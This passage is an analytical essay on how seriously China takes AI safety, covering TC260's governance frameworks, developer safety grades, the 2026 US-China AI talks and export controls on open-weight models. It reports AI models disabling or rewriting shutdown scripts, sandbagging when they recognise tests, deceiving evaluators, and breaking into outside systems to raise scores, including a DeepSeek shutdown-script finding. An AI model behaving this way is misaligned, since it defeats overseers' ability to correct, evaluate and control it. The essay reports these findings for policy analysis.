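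Two months later, TC260, the Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards, gave a partial answer in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 works on AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework uses Xi's terms "inherent" and "secondary" to classify risks. Its inherent risks include models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

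These are alignment problems by any ordinary definition, and TC260 also lists inadequate "safety alignment" in training as a cause of unreliable safeguards. Arcesati wrote before the framework came out. The framework shows that the officials and experts who turn such speeches into standards understand loss of control much as Western researchers do, though it doesn't prove what Xi had in mind in July.

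Critics can quote the same document. TC260 lists among AI's inherent risks that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures such as export controls" to cut off supplies of chips and software. The Initiative also opposed unilateral coercive measures, without specifying them, and TC260's original *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from 2024, states that its purpose is to implement the Initiative. Foreign export controls would be an odd inherent risk of AI unless *anquan* covers everything from deceptive models to interrupted chip deliveries.

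### Are the scientists speaking for the state?

The fullest collection of evidence for the defenders is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that China might join. The memo argues that China has signalled a willingness to cooperate since at least 2017, and that the signals come from its top leaders. China was also using safety language before Xi announced the Initiative. Three months earlier, in July 2023, its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

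Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a similar warning at Davos in January 2025, calling reckless competition in AI a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that in the same speech Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. The comparison presents safety as a way to make faster AI development possible.

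MIRI also quotes several scientists and scholars, whose views are much starker:

- Zeng Yi, who leads a safety institute in Beijing, told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and has signed a public call to pause large AI experiments.
- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist (and not the Fudan scholar Yao Xu), warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks.
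- Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wants the US and China to rebuild trust so that they can address those risks together.
- Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, complained in April 2026 that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

Xue's remark is about governance and would not be out of place in a foreign ministry statement. The others go well beyond Chinese policy. Zeng sees no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. TC260's framework makes innovation and development the "first priority" and treats risk as something to manage along the way. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In late 2025 CAICT, a major state-affiliated think tank, acknowledged the risk of losing control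 of highly general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. And when American AI leaders proposed slowing down in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

The scientists have official ties, however. Zhou's standards group belongs to TC260. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Xue praised the questions in Xi's speech when he appeared on state television. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wrote on the regulator's website that the 2025 framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival. Framework 3.0 also mentions risks to human survival, so some of the scientists' concerns have reached official texts. But when Xue, Zhou and Andrew Yao join foreign colleagues on safety statements, as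 they did on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), they act in their individual capacities, and their signatures do not commit Beijing to anything.

China also has an AI safety research community. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and 11 groups that wrote a substantial share of them. Concordia AI wants people to take this work seriously, but its reports aren't promotional. Its *World AI Conference Recap*, for example, calls the Action Plan's safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

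### How much of this binds Chinese developers?

The safety frameworks answer some questions the Initiative left open. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, supplied a five-level risk scale, from "low" to "extremely serious". It grades a risk by where the AI is used, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Framework 3.0 replaced Framework 2.0 a year later and added an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

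Developers can ignore all of this without breaking the law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. This gives the framework some force, because companies in China depend on the regulator's goodwill. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has avoided rushing out new binding laws and instead exerts influence through TC260.

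China has binding AI rules, but they do little to address the more extreme risks. It has regulated generative AI services since 2023, with checks before and after release that focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output, as Graylin and colleagues describe. It has also banned AI "partners" for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. That ban would meet the test for a safety commitment because it forbids an identifiable product to an identifiable group. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law adds no new duties, and China's guidelines for AI emergencies hardly mention the dangers of the most advanced models.

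Critics object to the censorship in these rules and in the technical standards behind them. A study cited in Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) also documents this censorship, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Yet a system that already checks models for banned speech could also check whether they help people make pathogens. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release.

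China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose leaders include Xue, Zeng and Andrew Yao. It emerged around the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and is a network of existing organisations rather than an agency. It seems to have published no staff or budget figures, and has no known power to make a company hand over a model. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 2025) say it has leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

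More of the technical capacity is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs a large evaluation platform called OpenCompass. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues see little public evidence that it can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Paul Triolo thinks the wider network of institutes is maturing into a serious partner for foreign institutes, while Graylin heard in Shanghai that regulators still worry mainly about information control and that companies treat safety as a matter of compliance. Both could be right, since the institutes can improve without gaining authority over companies.

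### How do Chinese developers score?

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. Scores follow the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
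| Anthropic (highest) | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (lowest) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

On this evidence, the Chinese companies are well behind the American leaders but no worse than the weakest Western companies. Z.ai and Alibaba do best on current harms, where they beat Meta, xAI and Mistral. This fits China's domestic rules, which are strictest about model output that reaches the public. The companies do badly on safety frameworks, the published plans for handling severe risks, which the state doesn't require.

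The grades should be read with some caution. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so their marks may partly reflect how little they publish. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI and organised the pause letter that Zeng signed. Zeng also sits on its grading panel and helps to lead CnAISDA, although the marks hardly suggest favouritism. The index covers only three Chinese companies, whereas *Red Lines* (2026), a US national-security assessment, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The index does not grade Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the most discussed Chinese model of the summer.

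Evaluations of the models themselves are not reassuring either. CAICT, the think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low, also tested coding models. Concordia AI reports that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, so companies that expect to do badly can presumably opt out.

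Concordia AI runs its own monitoring of frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it found that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Developers have since shown some signs of acting on safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on Kimi's use for cyber offence.

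Chinese developers told Graylin that US chip restrictions make safety worse, because a company short of computing power will skimp on testing. This is probably partly true, since thorough testing of a large model is expensive. But xAI also got an F, even though it has no shortage of chips.

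## Do China's actions abroad since 2023 favour one reading?

A government would sign a safety declaration that required no sacrifice whether it feared AI or only wanted good publicity. Better evidence comes from cases where a step towards safety would require China to give up sales, military options or standing abroad. There are few such cases, and China has not yet settled the most important one, which is whether to keep publishing its most capable models for anyone to download.

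### What has China agreed to?

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 calls for AI to be "designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe", and for international cooperation on its risks. China and the United States both signed, as MIRI notes, but signing did not require either country to restrict any company. Endorsing a text from a British summit may have been slightly awkward for China diplomatically, given its state media's complaints about Western rule-making. China's signature is therefore slight evidence that the Initiative was not purely a rival to Bletchley, but it is no evidence that China would restrain its own developers.

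China's own proposals since then have required it to give up just as little. In July 2026 its internet regulator issued an initiative on governing AI agents, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", according to DigiChina. The same month the think tank CAICT used a UN summit in Geneva to call on organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, as Tanner and colleagues report. Pooling could eventually require laboratories to give something up, because their best tests lose some of their value when shared. Anyone who has the questions can train a model to pass them.

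The American record sets a low standard for judging China. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, a White House adviser spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. The month before, the United States had led 34 other countries in a joint statement favouring a "pro-growth approach".

In November 2024 Xi publicly agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. This is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, since it names something that both states must avoid. But it falls short of a safety commitment, because outsiders have no way to tell whether either side is keeping it. The software that passes on a launch order, unlike a missile silo, does not show up in satellite photographs.

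The promise probably required little of either leader, since neither had an obvious wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China may have given up slightly more. Its arsenal is much smaller than America's, and a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to want automatic retaliation. But nobody can check whether the promise is kept, so in practice China still has that option.

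### What came of the 2026 talks?

China and the US held the first AI dialogue of that year's trade negotiations during the eighth round, in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular AI dialogue as the seventh of eight items. The two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

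The American account was the same in substance but used a grander name. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Starting the dialogue inside trade talks somewhat supports the diplomatic reading, because negotiators already exchanging tariff cuts can treat safety cooperation as another concession to trade. The same applies to Washington, whose main spokesman on the subject has been the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

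The incident channel is easy to set up, but using it could harm a government's interests. A government that reports an accident with one of its own country's models tells its main rival what the model can do and admits that a company lost control of it. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network. Beijing could report it at once, wait to see whether the Americans noticed, or decide that the incident was not serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold for reporting, none of the three responses would clearly break the agreement.

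China does not appear to have been more reluctant than the United States. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump accepted the alert system in September but was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi took a more measured tone and stressed human control. A country in second place has a reason to favour rules that slow the leader, so Xi's caution could be tactical. But China's foreign ministry rejected the idea of a slowdown that same month, which would be odd if China were either using safety to hold back its rival or deeply worried about it.

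In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that they also discuss what developers must do before release. For now there are few such duties to compare. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order from June that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release but disclaims any compulsory licensing. China's frameworks for the most severe risks are also voluntary.

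Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its latest chip restrictions. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two quite different ways: humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and humans must be involved before a "major military operation" begins.

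A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first version but probably not the second. Even the first might allow it, depending on what "involved" means, because an officer who had switched the drone on that morning could be said to have taken part. Both armed forces could probably comply with the second version without changing any of their weapons.

The Chinese account was vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that the account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military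 AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent may have overstated what Xi accepted, or Beijing may have accepted it but not wanted it on paper. China has used stronger language when it was not negotiating. In July 2023 its UN ambassador told the Security Council that the world must ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", as MIRI records. If Beijing meant that, Shenzhen was a good opportunity to get it in writing from the other leading AI power. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet.

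### Will China keep giving its models away?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or change it. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. The Initiative calls for making AI technology available on open-source terms and keeping AI under human control. A government will struggle to do both once models become dangerous enough.

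Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the model run it on their own machines, without those filters unless they add something similar.

China would lose a good deal by restricting these releases. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, they earn China goodwill abroad, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Open release also suits developers that are short of chips, because the models can run on other people's computers. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese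 technology.

In July 2026, however, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access to the most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Nine days after that report, Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech but also called for security and control. Webster concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance openness and control.

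Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a clampdown, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Officials evidently did not think the danger was great enough to stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments on the draft until 15 November. Effective immediately and until the revised catalogue takes effect, it also requires anyone exporting a listed technology to first register the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. This requirement covers sales and licences to foreigners, and cases in which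 a foreign owner takes control of the technology.

The draft is much less strict on open-weight models than the July reports suggested. Xinhua's interview-style explainer, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), sets out how the ministry would treat different cases.

| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Share technology that is already open-source or in published papers | No controls |
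| Open-source a restricted AI technology | Automatic licence or similar, with almost no wait |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Install a restricted model on a customer's systems abroad | Controlled |
| Install it in the company's own overseas cloud | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
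| Export AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Banned |

The ministry's first stated reason is safety. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, and said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) instead stress preventing the "outflow of core technologies". In July, Rebecca Arcesati had written in DigiChina's forum that it was unclear whether the limits under discussion reflected worries about alignment or about leaking know-how. Official sources support both misuse and leakage as reasons for the draft, but its examples are hacking tools rather than models that resist shutdown.

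The list seems aimed more at preventing technology leaks than at safety. Alongside malicious code, it includes methods for designing advanced chips and the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data. The same draft adds 12 solar-panel technologies, including the engineering for large polysilicon plants, which is not generally seen as a threat to human control.

The treatment of open-source releases supports the same conclusion. The draft makes publishing a model's weights one of the easiest exports, although it would need the closest examination if misuse were the main concern, because nobody can reverse it. The ministry also promises "more convenience and support" for technology that WAICO members need for capacity building and other joint work. This concession looks like a benefit of membership, since a technique that helps hackers is no safer when the recipient's government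 belongs to WAICO.

The ban on malicious-code technology is still a safety measure, but China gives up little by adopting it. China has little to gain from selling such tools, and its own networks are among the likely targets. The ban's effect will depend largely on how officials define the technology, because a strong general-purpose coding model can also write malicious code. If the ban covered those models, it would conflict with the easy terms for open source.

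Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so. That signal would be useful in negotiations whatever its effect on safety. It also fits poorly with the Initiative's complaint about countries that disrupt the AI supply chain, although the ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at nobody.

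A company, DeepSeek, has come closest to giving something up for the sake of safety. On 3 December it published a policy that requires one approval before it offers a model as a hosted service and another before it publishes the weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download, and with leading closed models. It presumably makes the first comparison because a new release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. This is reasonable for one developer, but if every developer does the same, each release raises the level of capability that the next one can reach without causing concern.

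DeepSeek will give something up under the policy only when it holds a model back. Even then, its motive could be commercial. Schaefer notes that rising training costs make closed models more tempting because they bring in more revenue, and a company that wanted to start charging for its best work could use a safety review as a pretext.

The same difficulty would arise if the Chinese government blocked a release. China would lose downloads and goodwill, but it would also keep technology from American rivals and gain a reputation for responsibility, which is valuable to a country that wants to lead on AI governance. When a government makes a sacrifice, observers can infer that it preferred the result to what it gave up, but not which part of the result it wanted. A private step would be better evidence of motive because it would earn no public reputation. For example, Beijing could alert Washington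 to an accident that only Beijing knew about. American officials might learn something from that, but the public probably would not hear of it.
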